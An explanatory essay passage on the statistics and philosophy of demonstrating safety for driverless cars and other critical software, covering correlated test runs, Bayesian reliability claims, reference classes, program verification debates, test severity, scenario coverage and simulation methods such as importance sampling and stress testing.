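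Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. When they wrote, Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Driverless taxis have since driven far more, and testers use simulators that concentrate on rare events, but neither changes the number of independent trials needed to support a given claim.

### A hundred runs of the same crossing

Testers have a reason to repeat each scenario, because a non-deterministic system may pass once by luck. But repeats of the same scenario are not independent trials. Suppose testers draw 100 pedestrian scenarios at random from the operational profile and run each one 100 times without a failure. They can't use those 10,000 clean runs to claim an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, because if the car copes once with a woman stepping out from behind a parked van, it will probably cope with her the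 next 99 times too.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if the choice of scenario makes no difference to the chance of failure, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs of each scenario and N runs in total, the effective number of independent trials is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect, a term that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 200 independent runs.

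| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective trials | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rule of thumb when there are no failures, but a simple case gives the same answer. Suppose the car handles most scenarios perfectly but fails half the time in a few bad ones, which makes ρ about 0.5. A hundred runs of a bad scenario would almost certainly include a failure. If a hundred scenarios are each run that many times without a failure, the limit on the share of bad scenarios is therefore 3%, and the limit on the failure rate is half of that, 1.5%. If the failure probability varies more smoothly between scenarios, the same correlation can give a limit near 0.6%, which is still about 20 times higher than 0.03%.

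Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because results that are all the same contain no variation to analyse. They have to use a value from systems that do fail, and those values tend to be high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven language models each judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve several steps and tools. Neither study concerns cars, whose correlation could be quite different.

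Mustahsan and colleagues view a high correlation favorably because it means the agent behaves consistently. But it also means that repeats add little to an estimate of the overall failure rate. The researchers work out how best to divide 400 runs among tasks when differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as differences between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Repeats are still worthwhile for a scenario that matters a great deal. A hundred clean runs at one dangerous crossing support a claim that the failure rate there is at most about 3%, as long as the random variation is independent from run to run.

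### What an assessor believed before the test

The 3/n limit leaves out everything testers knew beforehand. Bayesian statisticians start from a *prior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. A failure-free record can then support a stronger claim, but the added strength comes from the prior.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London showed in the early 1990s how little a clean record adds without one. Suppose an assessor has no idea how reliable a system is and considers every failure probability equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is

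(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Rushby notes that after 100,000 flight hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is only about 50%. All the airliners of one type may together fly a billion hours, and given the same record, the chance that those hours are failure-free is about one in 10,000. A failure-free record alone supports only weak predictions, over a period about as long as the record itself.

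An assessor usually knows something about a system, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right. Experts on critical software, by contrast, see few products and hardly ever learn the true failure rates. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two limited statements from the assessor. Of all the priors that fit those statements, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

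In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 75% exactly at one in 100,000. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to expose. After n clean tests, the confidence is

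0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This comes to 88% after 10,000 clean tests and reaches 95% after about 20,500. The 3/n rule would require 30,000 tests for the same limit, although its 95% means something different. If the assessor started at 50% instead of 75%, reaching 95% would take nearly 33,000 tests. The method uses a modest, explicit prior, but someone still has to justify the 75%.

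### When more clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In this example, with any such doubt, clean results raise confidence at first but eventually lower it. A good system that fails once in 100,000 demands has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. If the tests are all too easy, or the oracle misses failures, a bad system could easily pass all million. As the clean record grows, a bad system passing flawed tests becomes the more probable explanation.

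A few isolated failures can increase confidence, because they show that the tests can detect failures. In Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, confidence can approach certainty if some failures occur among enough failure-free miles, but an unbroken failure-free record eventually undermines it. A company with no recorded failures should therefore be able to show that its tests would have detected one. Even a small doubt can matter. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect.

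Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, since a fault-free system also passes every test. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As the system passes more tests of the same kind, the assessor's confidence levels off at about 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%.

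### Early service as evidence for later service

Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Xingyu Zhao built a broader argument on the possibility that software has no faults. It helps to explain how airliners can enter service although nobody has tested them for a billion hours. In Rushby's summary, the chance of surviving n flight hours without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ,

where P is the probability that the software has no faults, and q is its failure probability per hour if it has some. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If close scrutiny of the requirements, design and code justifies a P of 90%, the chance of no catastrophic software failure is at least 90% however long the aircraft fly.

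That isn't enough on its own. Among ten aircraft types with the same 90%, about one would have faults, and those faults could be frequent killers. The assessor needs some evidence that q is small, and early service can provide it. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a car fleet that completes a year without a failure, and ask about the following year. Let x be the chance that a faulty system has a clean year. If P was 50%, the chance of a second clean year is

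(0.5 + 0.5x²) / (0.5 + 0.5x).

The faults hardly ever matter if x is close to 1, and the first clean year has almost ruled them out if x is close to 0. The worst value of x is about 0.41, which gives an 83% chance of a second clean year. If P is 90%, the worst-case chance is 97%. The assessor can use these worst cases without knowing q.

The same reasoning can justify expanding a fleet in stages. Rushby suggests that flight tests can justify the first six months of service with only a few aircraft, and that those months can then justify the next six with more. If P is 90% and the next period contains nine times as much flying as all the previous ones, the worst-case chance that it passes without a failure is still about 93%. If a fault does appear, the authorities can ground the fleet while engineers fix it, as happened with the Boeing 787. But early passengers are then part of the test,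 and a worst-case chance of 3% or 7% of a catastrophic failure somewhere in the fleet is far from negligible, although the true risk may be much lower.

The conclusion depends on P, which is a judgement. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check whether such judgements lead to sound predictions. A learned system gives assessors little to scrutinise, and Salako and Zhao say that driverless-car software cannot be expected to be fault-free. If P is zero, the worst-case chance of a second failure-free year is also zero, even after a failure-free first year.

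Assessors could make the weaker claim that any remaining faults cause failures extremely rarely, but they would need grounds for that too. Rushby would instead apply the argument to a simple runtime guard. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the guard has a 10% chance of containing a fault. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at most one in 100,000 hours, provided the guard doesn't rely on the AI's own perception.

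### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change, that its operational profile is the same in testing as in use, and that the test oracle catches failures. A software update can undermine each of these assumptions.

Strictly speaking, an updated system is a new system, so the count of failure-free tests or miles restarts at zero. When a reactor protection system fails a test, engineers fix it and begin a new sequence of tests. This rule would be impractical for a driverless-car company that updates its software every month, because it would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour to collect 275 million miles on one version. A company's total mileage usually comes from many successive versions.

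Discarding the old miles seems wasteful if an update only changes the colour of a menu. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that assessors tend to reuse old evidence completely or not at all. In their example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

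Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but other researchers have applied similar reasoning to systems that developers believe they have improved. That belief is hard to justify. With ordinary code, engineers can often trace which functions depend on the line they changed, but retraining a network may change its response to any image, including those the old version handled correctly. A small patch to the route planner and a retrained vision system should therefore not get the same credit for the old version's record.

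An update can also change the operational profile. A car that merges more assertively will be in tight gaps more often, and a company may use a new version to start driving at night or on motorways. The old failure rate was then measured on the wrong mix of situations.

An update to the car's vision system can also affect the oracle if the oracle reads that system's logs, which is easier to overlook. If the oracle catches only a fraction d of failures, the limit after n clean runs is 3/(dn), so an oracle that misses half of them doubles the limit. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe another difficulty in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Once a monitor has detected danger and braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts must reconstruct from the logs whether braking was necessary. They also find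 that logs that record a failure, but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to be cautious. Testers can estimate d by giving the oracle recordings of known failures, and need to repeat this whenever an update changes the data it uses.

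## Philosophical arguments about what a passed test justifies

A limit such as 3/n applies to the next trip only if that trip is like the ones in the test, and arithmetic cannot establish that it is. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what could establish this. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have had a similar argument about tests and proofs of programs.

### Four ways to report a clean run

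Suppose a company runs its car once through each of 1,000 simulated crossings, and the log contains no failures. An engineer could describe this result in four ways, each a stronger claim than the one before.

| Claim | What it assumes beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|
| The testers saw no failure | (only that the report is truthful) |
| The car passed the suite | Every scenario ran as described, and the oracle would have caught any failure |
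| The car will not fail in use | Situations in use are like those in the suite, the car stays the same, and no pass was luck |
| The car cannot fail | No possible situation leads to a failure, including those that never arise |

The log would also contain no failures if the simulator had crashed at the second crossing, so even "the car passed" needs some support.

The largest inference is from the car passing the test suite to the car not failing in use. Even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real traffic, 1,000 clean runs justify only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the engineer should say that the car will seldom fail. The claim that it cannot fail covers every possible situation. A proof can sometimes support such a claim for a precisely specified property, but tests almost never can.

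### Which past situations are like the next one

Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones with bread. Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect the next similar loaf to do the same. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this expectation. *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone can't justify the expectation, because a loaf could poison us tomorrow without contradiction. An argument from experience would be circular, because it would already assume that the future resembles the past.

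No reply to Hume's problem of induction has satisfied everyone. But the problem is just as serious for bread and bridges as for driverless cars, so it is no reason to trust the cars less. We do, however, know better in some cases than in others which past cases are relevant. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. The fate of older chickens would have been a better guide than the chicken's own long record of being fed.

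Engineers can make the same mistake. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) paraphrases the company as first explaining that it had validated the code in February, that the code had run well for months, and that it had released only data that night. But the code had run well with other data, which didn't show that it would run well with the new file.

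Philosophers call the choice of comparison group the *reference class problem*. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending have paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there, so he can't be compared with others like him. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we compare him with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

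Suppose a company's car fails to yield once in 100,000 encounters overall, once in 20,000 in rain and once in 5,000 near schools. The car's next trip is past a school in the rain, and the company has too few trips in those conditions to estimate a rate. The rate could be higher than either the rain or the school figure, because wet windscreens and running children are more dangerous in combination. It could also be lower, if parents drive their children to the door when it rains. A narrower class of trips resembles the next trip more closely but contains fewer trips, and no past trip is identical to the next one.

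Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose one analyst predicts failures from the weather and another from the district, and their forecasts differ substantially on a tenth of all trips. The company can count the failures on those trips. At least one analyst will turn out to be wrong and can correct the forecast. The two forecasts therefore can't stay equally well supported while disagreeing about a large share of trips, though they can still disagree about any single trip. The method also needs enough failures to count, so it works much better for hard braking than for deaths.

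### When testing can show the absence of bugs

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The remark concludes a seldom quoted argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) about a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. The circuit could receive 2⁵⁴ different pairs, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. It would perform hardly any of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testers could not establish this by treating the circuit as a black box and had to use what they knew about its structure.

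The remark therefore holds whenever testers leave out at least one possible input and know nothing that connects it to the inputs they tried. If they know from the code that a function is a straight line, two correct answers are enough to show that it is the right line. If the set of inputs is small enough, they can try them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online essay on the remark, gives the example of a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today. A computer running 1,000 tests a second could try the roughly 7.3 million dates in about two hours. Even for Dijkstra's multiplication problem, a thousand processor cores that each do a billion multiplications a second could now try every input in about five hours.

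Exhaustive testing works only if the output depends on nothing but the input. A program with a memory can answer the same input correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so testers have to try every sequence of inputs. If the program makes random choices, an input that passed once may fail the next time. A driverless car has both problems, and there are far too many possible images to test them all.

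But Dijkstra was writing about the absence of bugs, and passengers only need dangerous failures to be rare. A car can have many bugs that almost never cause such a failure. Testing can support the claim that dangerous failures are rare, subject to the numerical limits and the choice of reference class.

### Proofs, their readers and the running machine

Dijkstra hoped programmers would structure programs so that they could demonstrate the programs' correctness. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that proofs of programs would never make anybody more confident in the programs. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss the proof, simplify it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. To show that a proof alone settles little, they describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists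 who obtained contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in either. The Japanese group gave way only when a third group's proof supported the Americans. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that nobody would read proofs about programs, because these are long and dull, and that a new version of a program could make its proof worthless.

They also had two objections that don't depend on readers. The first is that people's needs are informal and a program is formal, so somebody must translate one into the other, and no proof can cover that step. The second is that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if the two have independent origins, and developers often change the specification to fit a program that fails a check. Katz and colleagues had good reasons to excuse the 35 networks that broke one of their rules, but the rule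 was then no longer an independent check.

The prediction about confidence was wrong. De Millo and colleagues expected that no automatic verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real system, but engineers have since verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, and programs can check proofs that people would find too boring to read. According to Paulson, the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the journal that had printed the paper, objected that the paper contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with the most naive believers in it. In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) reports a similar complaint from a colleague of the editor who was reprinting the paper as a classic. The two objections about specifications have held up much better. They apply especially to a learned system whose training data serves as both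 specification and evidence.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that even a flawless proof could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program that runs on a physical machine. We can prove things about the algorithm, but we can learn how the machine behaves only from experience.

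In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and demanded to know why the journal had published it. They said that nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made such a claim. In the version then circulating, Hoare wrote that deductive reasoning from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. That version omitted the a phrase from Hoare's original sentence, "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise also omitted the phrase in his column on the dispute, and a mathematician at MIT wrote in to correct him. The phrase is important because a proof about a program always assumes something about the machine and its surroundings.

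In *Fetzer* (2019), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, argues against the claim that verification is impossible. He takes a specification that is true whatever happens and proves in one line that any program running on any machine meets it. This refutes the claim as worded, but only with a specification that rules nothing out.

Barwise gives a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Fetzer was right that a theorem tells us about the world only as far as its model fits, but this is true of all applied mathematics, including the mathematics of bridges and orbits. Engineers build computers to behave like their models, so the fit is unusually good. Barwise worried much more about the system's surroundings and users, and thought that modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling them.

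Trust in a running machine always rests partly on experience. When Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what his team still tests in the verified kernel, the answer included the parts assumed correct in the proof, the timing, and whether the interface is what its designers intended. The amount of experience needed depends on how well the model fits. People have so much experience with processors adding two numbers that nobody thinks about it, but far less with models of how pedestrians behave in the rain.

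### Easy suites and hard ones

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it were. She calls this probability the *severity* of the test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) treats severity as a minimal requirement for evidence. A claim that survives because nobody did much to refute it has not passed a severe test.

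Suppose the claim is that a car misses fewer than 10% of partly hidden pedestrians. An easy suite has 100 scenarios, mostly adults crossing in daylight, and only five include a partly hidden pedestrian. In a hard suite, all 100 scenarios include one. The car passes every scenario in both. If the claim were false, and the car missed 10% of partly hidden pedestrians but handled everything else, it would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score on the easy suite (0.9⁵), but only about a one in 38,000 chance on the hard suite (0.9¹⁰⁰).

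| Result | Chance that a car missing 10% would have scored lower |
|---|---|
| 100 out of 100 on the easy suite | 41% |
| 100 out of 100 on the hard suite | 99.997% |
| 97 out of 100 on the hard suite | 99.2% |

A score of 97% on the hard suite is therefore much better evidence for this claim than a perfect score on the easy one. A buyer who sees only the pass rates would wrongly prefer the perfect score. But how severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. If the easy suite matches the operational profile, it is the better guide to how often the car will fail in ordinary use, because the hard suite provides little information about how common hidden pedestrians are.

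Severity also depends on what the company did before it published its results. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, warns that cherry-picking makes wrong conclusions likely even when each separate test is sound. If a bad car has a 10% chance of passing each test suite, a company that runs ten suites and reports only the best result has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to report. Retraining the network on the scenarios it failed and then rerunning them has a similar effect, because the network may have learned little beyond those scenarios.

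Many statisticians would object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 candidate systems are safe, and a test catches 95% of the unsafe ones. About 50 unsafe systems pass along with the 10 safe ones, so a system that passes has only a 17% chance of being safe. Mayo accepts that being well tested differs from being probable, and aims for well-tested claims. A regulator probably needs both, but the 17% figure is only as reliable as the choice of those 1,000 systems as the reference class.

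A harder problem is that testers can calculate severity only for flaws they have thought of. A test suite full of hidden pedestrians may not test at all whether a car mistakes reflections in shop windows for people. Testers can plant faults, for example by blurring one camera, to see whether the suite catches them, but this doesn't show whether it would catch a fault that nobody has imagined.

### Trust without understanding

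Engineers could imagine more of these flaws if they knew how the network reaches its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires such knowledge. *Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in 2018. No person can follow every step of a large simulation, but they argue that scientists may still trust its results if they have good evidence that the method is reliable. That evidence can come from verification and validation, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

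The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies a patient's mood. London argues that careful trials matter more than explanations, partly because medical explanations are often wrong. For example, doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. But in a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

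The usual objection is that a trial covers only the kind of people who took part, and that extending the result to others requires some understanding of the mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. Comparing how the liver breaks down the poison in each species shows that people are closer to rats, which counting tumours in the two animals can't settle.

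Reliabilists can't easily avoid this problem, because a process is reliable only over some range of situations, and they need to say which range. A pedestrian detector may be reliable in California and unreliable in Norway, where people wear thick coats and the winter sun is low. We can't learn from the detector's record whether a Norwegian street falls within the same range as the Californian ones, but we might if we knew what the network responds to. If engineers find that it recognises people mainly by their moving legs, they know to test it on wheelchair users and people in long coats.

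But mechanisms aren't a complete answer either, as aspirin shows. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it relieves pain. His explanation didn't lead doctors to expect that aspirin could harm children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They learned of the link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, around 1980, after aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years, by comparing the medicines that sick and healthy children had taken.

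London seems right that good evidence of reliability can justify using a system nobody understands, under the conditions in which it was collected. Outside those conditions, some understanding of the system is very valuable, and Robin Bloomfield and Rushby require it in a safety case. The comparison with drugs also leaves out that updates can change software, while aspirin remains the same chemical from year to year.

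### What a driving examiner takes for granted

People who find these demands excessive often point out that we license human drivers after a short test, without examining their brains. In Britain the candidate drives for about 40 minutes. By the 3/n rule, 40 minutes without a dangerous error shows only that the candidate makes fewer than about 4.5 such errors an hour. Nearly all of an examiner's confidence must therefore come from something other than the length of error-free driving.

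Trust in someone who passes a driving test rests partly on what the candidate already knows. A 17-year-old has learned from years of walking along streets that a child may follow a ball into the road and that a man looking at his phone may not look up. The examiner doesn't test any of this. Shaw describes a chemical company that moved its plant monitoring into a central control room, then found that experienced operators had been noticing trouble from a new smell or a changed sound as they walked around. Nobody had written that knowledge down. Shaw argues that such knowledge barely appears in the digital data AI models learn from.

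The examiner also has a mind similar to the candidate's, and can tell a lot from a hesitation at a junction. Paulson thinks this kind of judgement fails for computers. A motorist who takes a car for a short drive can predict fairly well how it will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. A car that behaved like a computer system might drive beautifully but explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Neural networks usually handle small changes better than that, but AlexNet labelled a school bus an ostrich after a small change to the image.

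Finally, millions of people have taken much the same driving test and then driven for decades, so insurers know roughly how a new driver will do. That record isn't especially reassuring, since drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Tests are longer when more lives depend on one person. American airlines normally can't hire a pilot with fewer than 1,500 hours of flying, and they check their captains in simulators throughout their careers.

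AI systems have only part of this background. Networks learn a good deal about streets from human examples, but testers can't assume that a network that handles the ball correctly also expects the child. Driverless cars do have an advantage over people in that every copy of a software version is the same driver. The record of a thousand cars therefore applies directly to the next one, whereas one teenager's good record is little evidence of how another will drive. Regulators could also build up a history of how systems that passed a given test later performed, but it would grow slowly because there are few developers and updates are frequent.

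The same uniformity makes it more dangerous to license bad software by mistake than a bad driver. The driver might drive 10,000 miles in the first year, while a company can copy the software into every car it owns.

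## Simulations, test tracks and flight tests

Before a company installs new software across a fleet, it can test the software in staged dangerous situations. In a simulator, a child can run out from behind a van a thousand times without anyone getting hurt. Testers can also change one condition at a time, which they can't do on a public road, where two encounters always differ in many ways. If the car stops for the child under cloud but hits her when the sun is low, and the two runs are otherwise identical, the sun made the difference, though with a non-deterministic car testers need many runs of each kind to be sure.

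### From a sentence to a test case

A *scenario* describes a situation in which testers run a system, including its actors and parameters. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes three levels of detail, which international standards have since adopted. A *functional scenario* describes the situation in ordinary language, such as "a woman steps into the road from behind a parked van". A *logical scenario* turns the description into parameters and gives each a range. The car might be travelling at 20 to 50 kilometres an hour, and the woman might be 5 to 40 metres ahead when she comes into view. A *concrete scenario* gives each parameter a single value, such as 40 kilometres an hour and 20 metres.

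Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and every continuous range contains infinitely many of them, so testers have to pick values at intervals or draw them at random. They can also start from concrete scenarios and work back to logical ones. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes finding concrete scenarios in recorded data and assigning each to a logical scenario, or creating a new logical scenario if none fits.

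Testers turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding the expected behaviour. "The car must not touch her" is a reasonable criterion if she appears 20 metres ahead, because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard can stop from 40 kilometres an hour in about 14 metres. If she appears 10 metres ahead, the same car will still be doing about 28 kilometres an hour when it reaches her. A human driver who takes a second to react would hit her before touching the brake. Testers then have to decide whether the car passes because it did better than that driver, or fails because it should have slowed down before passing the van.

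### What a coverage figure counts

If a logical scenario has ten parameters and testers choose ten values for each, there are 10 billion combinations. At one run a second, trying them all would take about 317 years. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions. Testers therefore report *coverage*, the share of items on some list that their runs have included.

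Testers can measure how much of a program they have tested by the share of its lines of code that the tests execute. The Department of Defense warns that this measure does not necessarily show whether a whole autonomous system has been tested adequately. It is especially weak for a neural network, which typically does the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with one photograph may execute every line.

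The list can also contain road types, kinds of conflict or pairs of parameter values. Ten parameters with ten values each give 4,500 pairs of values. Each run includes 45 of them, so about 200 well-chosen runs can include them all. Those runs will reveal any failure that always occurs when two particular values coincide. But a car might fail only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian's coat is dark. With ten values for each parameter, this combination occurs in about one run in 1,000, so the 200 runs would probably miss it.

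A test suite can cover every situation on its list and still miss those that nobody listed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has measured this gap in its own scenario library. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reviews 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else's surprising move. Each was based on an occasion when a test driver had taken over from the car. The library did not cover 106 of these collisions, about a quarter. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include.

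Waymo added the missing scenarios. Measuring how much the library still lacked would require a new batch of events, but a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate from past events. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about equal to the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If 20 of the 419 events were unique, this chance would be about 5%. The estimate depends on how finely testers divide events into kinds, and it fails if the car moves to a different city.

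### Making rare crashes common

Suppose a simulated car hits somebody once in a million runs when the simulator draws its runs from the operational profile. If p is the probability of such a crash and n is the number of runs, we expect np crashes, and the count varies by about √(np). The relative error in the estimate of p is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs.

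*Importance sampling* makes dangerous runs more frequent and then corrects for having done so. If run x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the altered simulator, a crash in that run counts not as 1 but as P(x)/q(x). The estimated crash probability is

(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a crash.

If the altered simulator raises the crash frequency to 1% and every crash has a weight of 1/10,000, about 10,000 runs will produce the 100 crashes. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives an estimated crash probability of one in a million. The 3/n limit does not apply because the runs no longer come from the operational profile. However, testers must know how probable each run is in real traffic to calculate its weight.

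The method can go badly wrong if the weights are uneven. Suppose that half of the real crashes involve parked vans and half involve glare, and that the altered simulator produces plenty of van crashes but only one glare crash in 100,000 runs. About nine times in ten, a test of 10,000 runs will include no glare crash and give an estimate of 0.5 in a million, half the true figure. Otherwise it will usually include one, whose very large weight will raise the estimate to about 5.5 in a million. The average over many tests is correct, but the testers run only one. If it includes no glare crash, they will estimate its error from the van crashes alone, and the error will look small.

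Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, showed how much time the method can save. Their simulated traffic mostly drives the way people do in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network makes a surrounding vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Learning which moments to choose was difficult because almost all driving is uneventful. The team solved this by deleting the uneventful steps, more than 99% of the total, from the training data.

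Each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million tests in ordinary traffic and about 3.2 times in 1,000 in the trained traffic, or 20,000 times as often. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only about 91,000 in the trained traffic. That was still about ten times the 9,400 needed with perfectly even weights. The researchers also ran 234 million ordinary tests as a check, and the two estimates agreed.

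Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles, so that a crash did no damage. To estimate the crash rate, they needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million. But they varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, not the weather. Their estimate is also only as accurate as their model of how often human drivers cut in.

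### Searching for failures without counting them

Testers who want to fix faults don't need to know how probable each one is. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls part of the simulated world, such as the errors in a car's sensors. It receives a reward for causing a collision, and the reward is larger if the errors were more probable. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions with fairly plausible errors. A group at Stanford University had applied the method to simulated cars by 2018, but for years researchers tried it mostly on simple driving programs that crash easily.

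Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the simulator adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that car is. They also tried a newer method, which trains a diffusion model (the kind of network that generates images) to produce error patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30%, and retrains the model on those.

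| Method | Runs after any training | Runs ending in a collision | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | Extremely improbable |
| Diffusion model | 300 | About 3% | About as probable as in ordinary runs |

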